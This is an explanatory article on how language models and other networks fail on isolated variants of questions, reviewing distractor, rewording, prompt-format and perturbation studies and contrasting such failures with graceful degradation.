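| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% |

Most of these losses are much smaller than BiDAF's, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Sun and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. OpenVLThinker, for example, was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. More surprisingly, all six reasoning models lost more accuracy to distractors than the ordinary models did. Blur, noise and similar damage to the same 506 images did not consistently reduce the reasoning models' accuracy more.

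Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they added meaningless letter strings to questions. More reasoning made GPT-5.5's answers more stable. The two results may be compatible, because a written chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to use a meaningful detail, and random letters contain none. This is only a guess, since the studies tested different models on different questions.

The models' written answers support the idea that the distractors affected their reasoning. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its correct ones. The distractor may not have caused every error, because GPT-5 got some of the same questions wrong without it.

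### Word problems with an unnecessary number

Language models doing arithmetic have made errors like BiDAF's. The GSM-NoOp test, from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), adds an irrelevant remark to a primary-school word problem. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

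All 25 models in the test scored lower with the added remarks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, the strongest model on this test, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. (The paper's better-known half changes the names and numbers in a problem rather than adding a remark.)

In most cases, these models could solve the problem but added an unnecessary operation that used the irrelevant number. Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that models often subtracted when a remark described some items as smaller, and multiplied when it mentioned a discount. They suggest that the word problems in the training data contained only necessary information. A model trained on such problems could learn to use every number in a problem. That rule is a shortcut because it works on the training data but isn't what makes an answer correct.

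Worked examples did not reliably prevent these errors. The researchers gave models eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant remark, followed by the version with the remark. The models only had to repeat the same steps, but several did no better than before. Some models with lower scores on ordinary problems improved considerably, and the researchers could not explain why.

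Some remarks are less plainly irrelevant than the small kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the price difference, but a careful person might wonder why the question makes it a condition.

The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier. Their scores are useful as history and illustrate the error clearly, but they are weak evidence of how often current models would subtract the five kiwis.

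### Documents and old conversations

Chatbots often receive far more irrelevant material than one sentence. A search may return the wrong documents, or a long conversation may have moved on to another subject. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) imitated these situations with NoisyBench, which combines 11 existing datasets. They ran each question alone, with a random document, with a random conversation, and with a hard distractor, which was a passage that a language model had written to suit that question. They filtered out material that might help with the answer.

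The effect varied greatly from task to task, as the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro show.

| Task | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Hard distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SealQA (search questions) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG (combining documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue (combining documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini (mixed reasoning) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
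| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Self-awareness questions | 97.9 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Survival-instinct questions | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench, retail (customer service) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| TauBench, airline (customer service) | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

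With a hard distractor, Gemini's score dropped by 51 points on MultihopRAG but by only 4.5 on AIME25. AIME25 has 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

Lee and colleagues summarize each row of scores with a harmonic mean, which makes the drop in performance look worse than an ordinary average would. For *n* scores, the harmonic mean is *n*/(1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + ... + 1/*x*ₙ), and one very low score pulls it down sharply. The ordinary average of 90 and 10 is 50, but their harmonic mean is 18. Hard distractors lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 38.3% when its 11 results are combined with the harmonic mean, and by about 29% with an ordinary average.

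The gap is wider for the paper's most striking figure, an 80.6% loss for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its already low score on the retail task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of the drop in the harmonic mean. The loss is about 45% when measured with an ordinary average, which is still severe.

Other models failed on different tasks, and Gemini's failures would have been a poor basis for predicting those of the full-size DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 6.7 points to hard distractors on MultihopRAG, where Gemini had lost 51. On AIME25, where Gemini had lost little, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 76.0 to 41.4. Random documents harmed DeepSeek-R1 more than hard distractors on MultihopRAG, cutting its score from 70.0 to 41.0.

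Random documents lowered Gemini's score on the BBQ bias test from 94.0 to 90.0, and random conversations lowered it to 84.0. Lee and colleagues argue that even random material can undo a model's safety training, but they cite a fall to 60.5, which is the result with hard distractors. The drops with random material are much weaker evidence for their claim.

The researchers measured how similar in meaning each distractor was to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. This fits the explanation that models spend effort on whatever looks relevant. But the most similar distractors were presumably the hard distractors, which a language model had written for those specific questions, so some other property of those passages may have contributed to the errors.

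Another experiment added misleading numbers to simple arithmetic questions and measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word a model produces. A small Qwen model put much more attention on the added text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This resembles BiDAF taking its answers from the added sentence, though the extra attention could be either a cause or a symptom of the confusion.

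Lee and colleagues also tried several remedies on three smaller models. Changing the prompt rarely helped much, and training on examples of good answers usually made results worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better, particularly when the reward also depended on picking out the useful information. On MultihopRAG with hard distractors, this training raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 26.0 to 45.0, but that of Qwen3-4B only from 29.0 to 32.0.

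The training and test questions came from different sources, but Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to write the hard distractors for both. The models may therefore have learned to recognize only that style of distractor, as BiDAF did. Testing them on a different style, like the test that revealed this problem in BiDAF, would help show whether they did.

### Irrelevant rules

Large amounts of irrelevant material don't always cause errors. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave models four linked rules ("if A then B", "if B then C" and so on), using random strings as names, and asked whether the last item in the chain followed from the first. They mixed in up to 128 rules about other items, meant to share no names with the chain.

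At least five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gave no wrong answers with 128 irrelevant rules. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got only 65% right with 64 such rules. Size did not explain the difference, since the smaller Qwen3.5-9B also had a perfect score.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the correct answer to every question in this part of the test was "True". A model that always answered "True" would have scored 100%. Some models may have done this. In another part of the test, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. Two of the models with perfect scores, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never gave that answer.

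The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing because the model evidently did not answer "True" to everything. It gave the expected "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of its trials with a contradiction.

The samples were also small, with 20 questions for each number of rules. The usual 95% confidence interval for 20 right answers out of 20 extends down to 84% accuracy, and the interval for the DeepSeek model's 65% is roughly 43% to 82%. The DeepSeek model is probably less accurate than the models with perfect scores, but the test can't rule out occasional errors by those models.

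### Harmless and harmful distractors

The best-supported difference between harmful and harmless distractors is that the harmful ones more closely resemble the question. Jia and Liang's distractor sentences repeated most of the question's words, and they did less damage to short questions, where they had fewer words in common with the question. The irrelevant rules in the logic test shared no names with the chain, so a model could discard them by checking names alone.

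The task also matters. In MultihopRAG, a model has to find its answer in the documents it receives, so it might look for the answer in a convincing extra document, whereas an AIME25 problem contains everything needed to solve it. This difference would explain Gemini's results on those two datasets, but it doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1's large loss on AIME25 or explain why Gemini lost almost nothing on SealQA, which also requires the model to use documents.

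A distractor may also do harm by resembling the task in form. On the retail task, where the model talks with a customer, random conversations hurt Gemini far more than random documents did. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. Perhaps the models had trouble telling where the random conversation ended and the customer's began, although Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

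None of these differences explains why material unlike the question in both content and form also does harm. A random document lowered Gemini's score on the GPQA science questions from 84.4 to 72.0. Zhang and colleagues' meaningless letter strings also did harm.

The logic test could separate the effect of resemblance from that of quantity by adding irrelevant rules that share a name with the chain. If the chain runs from A to E, for example, the rule "if C then X" shares the name C but leaves the answer the same. If 64 such rules caused more errors than 64 unrelated rules of the same form, the shared names would be responsible.

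## Do rewordings and changed numbers also flip answers?

A model can also go wrong after a change that adds nothing to the question, such as a new name, different numbers or another layout. Researchers test for this with variant families, which are sets of versions of one test item that all require the same skill.

Rewordings and changed numbers flipped answers in the models of 2023 and 2024. Changing the numbers in one short riddle took GPT-4 from almost always right to almost always wrong. But average scores fell less than early reports suggested, and some of the strongest models of 2024 lost almost nothing on primary-school problems with new names and numbers. They did much worse when a small edit to a harder problem made the familiar method fail.

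### One word problem, fifty versions

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of primary-school word problems. Its questions and answers are public, so a model may have been trained on them. To get new questions, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates, which they called GSM-Symbolic.

One of the original problems involves 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, 62 toys in total. The question is how many balls were in the tube. The template replaces the numbers with variables, so the answer becomes *total* − (*x* + *y* + *z*). Each variable has a permitted range, and other conditions ensure the answer is a sensible whole number. A program fills in the blanks, including the names, to make 50 versions of each problem.

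This gave Mirzadeh and colleagues 50 sets of 100 questions, each containing one version of every problem. They checked ten versions of each template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Except for OpenAI's o1 models, which didn't allow it, they made each model pick the most probable next word at every step, so a different answer reflects the changed question and not a random choice of words.

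| Model | Score on the 100 originals | Average over the 50 sets | Standard deviation between sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |

Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of problems than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in the problems, scores stayed close to those on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more.

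Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. Critics have since disputed both the spread and the drop.

### Is the spread larger than chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that the spread is unremarkable. If a model has the same probability *p* of getting any question right, the standard deviation of its score out of 100 is √(100*p*(1 − *p*)). For Gemma2-9B, with *p* at about 0.79, that is 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation was 3.0, so the scores varied less than this simple model of chance predicts.

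A spread of that size still implies that many answers flipped. If a model got every version of some problems right and every version of the others wrong, all 50 sets would have the same score. Only mixed families, with some versions right and some wrong, produce any spread. Each one adds at most 0.25 to the variance, which happens when the model gets half the versions right. Gemma2-9B's variance was about 8.9, so at least 36 or so of its 100 families must have been mixed. For GPT-4o, whose average hardly moved, the same calculation gives at least 14. (Both numbers are rough, since they come from only 50 sets.)

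In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues made a related reply, arguing that someone who really understands a problem should still solve it when the names change, so the spread for an ideal reasoner would be close to zero. They reported that Gemma2-9B did not behave this way, even on problems it had solved in their original form. They conceded that people also make occasional mistakes, but thought these would be very rare with such simple sums.

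Ivanova and colleagues are right that the spread in total scores is unsurprising for a model with this accuracy. But pointillistic failure concerns individual questions, so it still matters that a model solves one version of a problem and misses the next.

### Is the drop real?

A score based on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini's 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 93%, and its GSM-Symbolic average of 82.1% falls inside that range. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of them. (A difference counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.) Three models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

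Two of those four significant results, including the only improvement, are themselves doubtful. The published table gives the same GSM-Symbolic average and standard deviation for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b, and does the same for the two versions of Llama3-8b, which looks like a copying error.

Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they compared groups of seven models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different test and found a significant change for most models, but that test treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact. They accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

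Harder arithmetic could also explain part of the drop. In the toy problem, the original total is 62 and the answer is 14, but the template only allows totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models got plain additions right and used this to estimate how much the larger numbers lowered accuracy. Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations in the problem right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers only one template, though, and the numbers in the others may not have increased as much.

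In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. For a solution with three equations, that difference would lower accuracy by less than two points, but the model's accuracy fell by about eight. Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain much of the drop for some models but little for others.

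Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, had better data because they reran 20 of the models and kept the result for every question. Their statistical model gives each problem its own level of difficulty, so it compares each original with its own 50 versions. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20 models. They confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than in the originals. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

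Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write a short computer program for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Large numbers no longer had a significant effect. For Phi-2, the gap between the original problems and the new versions also stopped being significant, which suggests that its trouble was mostly with arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no explanation for the gap except patterns learned from the training data.

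A test with 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points, so a non-significant result doesn't show that new numbers have no effect on a model. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that all language models do substantially worse on the new versions.

### Primary-school problems since 2024

The table shows almost no drop for GPT-4o and a slight rise for o1-mini. Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so their results describe the weaker models in the original group.

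*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a March 2026 rerun of 1,000 of the questions with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the leading models, which now handle elementary arithmetic robustly. The post is mainly about irrelevant remarks, as in the kiwi problem, so it is weaker evidence about names and numbers, but its conclusion is consistent with the results for GPT-4o and o1-mini.

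These tests were all in English. The MGSM-Pro dataset has five versions of each problem in a multilingual benchmark, and models were tested on it in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many languages with little training text, according to the page on Kosei Uemura at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. A model that copes with new numbers in English may therefore still fail on them in another language.

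### Alice's brothers and sisters

GSM-Symbolic gives each model one attempt at each version. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, instead asked one very short problem many times, in four versions. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? His sisters are Alice's *M* sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is *M* + 1.

| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
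| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 answered each version 60 times with each of three sets of instructions. It was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. The two versions differ only in that Alice has four brothers and one sister in one, and four sisters and one brother in the other. Chance can't explain that gap, because if GPT-4 had a 50% chance of being right on each version, its score over 60 attempts would nearly always fall between 37% and 63%.

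Alice's brother might have half-sisters, which arguably makes the problem ambiguous. But that possibility exists in all four versions, so it can't explain why a model succeeds on one and fails on another.

Nezhurina and colleagues also ruled out several simpler causes by keeping the description of the family and changing the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Most models, including some that had never solved the original problem, were right nearly every time in all four versions. The question about girls has the same answer as the original, *M* + 1. So the models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

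Most models did badly on every version of the original problem, which is inability rather than pointillistic failure. GPT-4o did best, averaging about 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 43%. The large differences in score between versions appeared in these stronger models. On the low-scoring versions, the most common answer was wrong, so taking the majority of repeated answers would not have helped.

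Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average score, although the word "she" already gives that information. Scores still varied widely between versions of the problem. With the added sentence, GPT-4o was right nearly every time on versions 2 and 4 but much less often on 1 and 3.

Those results may follow a rule, since Alice has more brothers than sisters in versions 2 and 4 and more sisters than brothers in versions 1 and 3. The order in which the siblings are mentioned fits less well, because version 2 starts with the sisters and version 4 with the brothers. Four versions are too few to confirm a rule, but testing all 49 combinations of numbers from one to seven would show whether the errors are scattered or follow a rule that an observer could learn.

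Nezhurina and colleagues also report strong swings across versions of the Alice problem for two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini. Because these models are early, the result doesn't establish whether the systems of 2026 still make the error.

### Changes of layout

Changing only the formatting of a prompt, the text that a user gives to a model, can also change the model's answers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, using prompts that contained a few solved examples followed by a new question. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats that meant the same thing.

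That figure is a maximum, not a typical effect, but larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues also found that how well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. If a benchmark uses a single format for every model, part of the difference between two models' scores may come from the format.

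Prompt format also affects the GSM-Symbolic results. The eight models whose scores changed significantly in the rerun were all tested with the original prompt, which includes eight solved examples. Długosz and colleagues tried four other ways of writing the solutions, two in ordinary language and two as programs. For five of the eight models, the gap between the original questions and the new versions was not significant with any of the four.

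A new layout can itself cause failures. Llama-3-8B did much worse with the two new ordinary-language layouts and often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time. A score of zero for an empty answer is weak evidence that the model could not do the sum.

The 76-point figure comes from open models from 2023 and is a poor guide to current chatbots. But Długosz and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which small changes, such as a different separator, still altered models' outputs, apparently regardless of model size.

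### When the familiar method stops working

In all the tests so far, the solution method stays the same and the model should keep using it. A model can also have the opposite fault, called overstability, where it keeps using a method after an edit has made that method wrong. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for both faults on the same problems.

Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. The original method still solves the simple version, which usually has new numbers. The hard version needs a different method, although the students changed as little of the text as possible. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorized answer.

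| Model | Originals | Same method works | Same method fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The three top reasoning models lost at most 1.5 points on the simple versions. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of progress, because older models in an earlier study by Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy after similar changes.

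Some small models still depended heavily on problems they had probably seen. MATH is split into training and test problems. On the training problems, MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple versions. On the test problems, its accuracy was 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple versions.

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions, but this alone doesn't prove that they were overstable. The hard versions require more difficult mathematics, and a person would probably do worse on them too. The models' wrong answers are better evidence of overstability than the drop in their scores.

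One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table to give a presentation are sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker must therefore be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

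Claude made this error in three of its 20 attempts at the hard version. It got ten right and made other errors in the remaining seven. Another original problem asked for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the changed version asked for only the smallest, which is 10. In a quarter of its attempts at the changed version, o1-mini gave every solution, as if it were still answering the original question.

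Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by each of these two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorized methods or questions. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. A higher share makes sense for o1-mini, the stronger model, because it makes fewer ordinary mistakes, such as slips in algebra. The newest models in this study are from around the end of 2024, so the size of the drop may be quite different today.

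Showing models the original problem with its solution helped nearly all of them on the simple versions, since they could copy the method. On the hard versions, it supplied useful mathematics for some problems but misled the models on others they had previously solved. These two effects largely cancelled out, and accuracy rose by less than five points for most models.

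## How does this differ from graceful degradation?

Graceful degradation is a gradual loss of average performance as inputs get harder or conditions get worse. Pointillistic failure concerns which inputs a system gets wrong. A system can therefore show both, and tests suggest that many language models do.

### From engineering to neural networks

Graceful degradation is an engineering term, which TechTarget's dictionary entry defines as a system's ability to keep limited functions even after a large part of it stops working. A computer network that loses half its servers might respond more slowly but stay online. The opposite is catastrophic degradation, and the *degradation* entry in ATIS's telecommunications glossary lists "graceful" and "catastrophic" as the two usual categories. Dhall, a software architect, applies the idea to programs that respond to a fault by cutting back to their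 most critical services. For example, an online shop might stop recommending products but continue to take orders.

The vision scientist David Marr extended the idea from broken parts to poor data. His *Early Processing of Visual Information*, an MIT memo from 1975, sets out four principles for designing complex symbolic systems. One of them, graceful degradation, is that a system given poor data should still deliver at least part of the answer. For example, a program that can't identify the animal in a blurred photograph might still report its size and position.

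In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled the mind with neural networks, claimed graceful degradation as an advantage of their approach. Their best-known work is *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues published in 1986. In the networks they favoured, many connections jointly store each piece of knowledge, and each connection helps to store many pieces. Removing a few connections therefore tends to weaken many answers slightly rather than wipe out one. A conventional program, by contrast, may stop working altogether if someone deletes a single line.

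The connectionists made a similar claim about noisy inputs. One of their networks stored facts about the members of two fictional gangs. It could retrieve the right man from a description with one wrong detail, because the description still matched him better than anyone else. They added that this works only if the wrong detail doesn't make the description a closer match for another member.

A system can meet that condition and still have pointillistic failures. Suppose a classifier gives one picture of a bus a score of 0.80 for "bus" and 0.10 for "truck", and another picture of a bus 0.45 for "bus" and 0.43 for "truck". If damage or noise moves each score by up to 0.05, the first picture keeps its label but the second may lose it. When only a few pictures have such close scores, average accuracy falls only slightly, so the degradation is graceful. But each picture that loses its label goes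 from right to wrong in one step, and a person can't tell by looking which pictures had close scores.

The connectionists' claim also has little bearing on an undamaged network with a clear input. Inception-v3, for example, had no missing connections when it mislabelled objects rotated by about 8 degrees.

### Two questions about harder inputs

People often merge two questions: how fast a system's average performance falls as inputs get harder, and how well an input's difficulty predicts whether the system will fail on it.

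A sharp drop in performance can be predictable. A calculator with an eight-digit display can show 99,999,999 but not the next whole number, and anyone can work out this limit by counting the digits.

Item response theory, a set of statistical models that test designers use, can be used to compare sharp and gradual drops. One of its standard formulas is *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where "exp" means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. *P* is the probability of a right answer, *θ* (theta) is the ability of the person or system taking the test, and *b* is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale as ability. When difficulty equals ability, *P* is one half. The number *a*, called discrimination, sets how steeply *P* falls as difficulty rises past ability.

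The table compares two imaginary systems that both have an ability of 0. One has an *a* of 4 on every question and the other has an *a* of 0.5, although test designers usually treat *a* as a property of the question.

| Difficulty (*b*) | Chance of a right answer, *a* = 4 | Chance of a right answer, *a* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 99.97% | 73% |
| −1 | 98% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% |
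| 2 | 0.03% | 27% |

On a test with equal numbers of questions at each level, both systems score 50%. The system with the gentle slope looks more graceful, but its failures are harder to predict. An observer who predicts success below a difficulty of 0 and failure above it, and guesses at random at 0, will be right about 89% of the time for the steep system and 64% for the gentle one.

In this formula, *a* controls both how fast accuracy drops and how well difficulty predicts failure, which may be why people merge the two questions. But an observer who knows something besides difficulty may be able to predict failures even when accuracy drops slowly. For example, a test might have five topics and five levels of difficulty. A system can answer geography questions only at level 1, history questions up to level 2, and so on up to chemistry, where it can answer all five levels. Its average accuracy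 falls steadily from 100% at level 1 to 80%, 60%, 40% and finally 20%. Anyone who knows its limit in each topic can predict every failure. Another system could have the same averages but miss questions at random within each level. An observer who sees only the averages can't tell the two systems apart.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in family consistency, the share of variant families in which a system gets every version right. Suppose a test has 1,000 families of 10 variants each. System A gets every variant wrong in 100 families and everything else right, so its accuracy and family consistency are both 90%. System B has an independent 10% chance of failing each variant. Its expected accuracy is also 90%, but its expected family consistency is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

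| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | about 90% |
| Families with every variant right | 900 | about 349 |
| Families with some right and some wrong | 0 | about 651 |
| Families with every variant wrong | 100 | almost certainly 0 |
| Family consistency | 90% | about 35% |
| Chance that a sibling fails after one failure | 100% | 10% |

A user who sees System A fail on one variant knows to avoid that whole family, and a user who sees it succeed on one knows it will handle the other nine. With System B, the result on one variant doesn't help the user predict the result on the next.

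System B fails pointillistically within families, and System A may do so between families if the 100 it fails look much like the ones it solves. For example, System A might solve every problem about sharing sweets and fail every problem about sharing marbles.

A benchmark with one question per family would give both systems a score of about 90%. Adding a second variant to each of 100 families would be enough to distinguish them. System A would never get one variant right and the other wrong, while System B would have this mixed result in about 18 families. Real models can fall anywhere between these extremes. Gemma2-9B must have had mixed results in at least about 36 of the 100 GSM-Symbolic families, so it did not behave like System A.

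As with Marcus's number-copying network, a hidden rule could make System B's errors predictable. If System B failed whenever the correct answer ended in 7, its errors would look scattered to a user, but a developer who noticed the rule could predict them all. A claim that failures are unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the observer knows. Methods for predicting single failures work by giving the observer more information.

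### Changes of input and changes between runs

System B's 10% failure rate could also mean either that it always fails the same variants or that it has a 10% chance of failing each variant on every attempt. Testing each variant only once would not distinguish between the two.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Even at zero, where the model should always pick the most probable word, its output still varies somewhat between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to causes such as arithmetic rounding and changes in server load.

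To separate the two kinds of variation, a tester has to run the original and changed inputs several times each. The Alice problem passes this check, since GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

Two common measures summarize repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a magazine essay, gives the example of a model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time. In four attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once but a 41% chance of succeeding every time.

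That calculation works for a single task but not for an average over many tasks. A model that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 also averages 80%, but its pass^4 is 80% rather than 41%. The gap between the average and pass^*k* therefore gives some idea of how the failures are distributed across tasks.

Arachne reports that GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks on average, and about 21% in all four attempts, on a banking version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. If it had the same 37% chance on every task, it would complete about 2% four times in a row. Much of its success must come from tasks it completes reliably.

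The same essay reports that GPT-5.5 Pro averages about 78% on TaxBench, a test of tax work, and succeeds five times in a row about 29% of the time. Five independent attempts, each with a 78% chance of success, would all succeed about 29% of the time, and that is the lowest figure possible with that average. Either the model had almost the same chance of success on every task, which seems unlikely, or someone calculated the figure by raising the average to the fifth power.

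Rabanser and colleagues argue that a fixed set of failures is safer than one that changes with each run, because developers can find the fixed failures and guard against them. This holds for a program that receives the same requests every day, but a fixed set helps less when the failures are scattered among variants of the same request, because users rarely use the exact words a developer has tested.

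### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how well people's judgments of difficulty predict a model's errors. They used 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project, dating from 2020 to 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as reformatting a list, and each kind was worded in 15 natural ways.

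Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of carries for addition, the number of letters for anagrams and how little known the city was for geography. They then asked people how hard they expected questions to be, and used a logistic curve to convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means people expect the average person to fail half the time. Unscrambling "efe" scores about 18, "ngiotuq" about 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" about 97.

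Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high for all the models except the BLOOM models on addition. Human expectations are therefore a useful guide to these models' accuracy. But models still made errors on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on them, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions from easy to medium difficulty.

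These models became less accurate on average as difficulty increased, but they also made errors on easy inputs that could not be predicted from difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that can add 50-digit numbers but gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, though it may answer correctly when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

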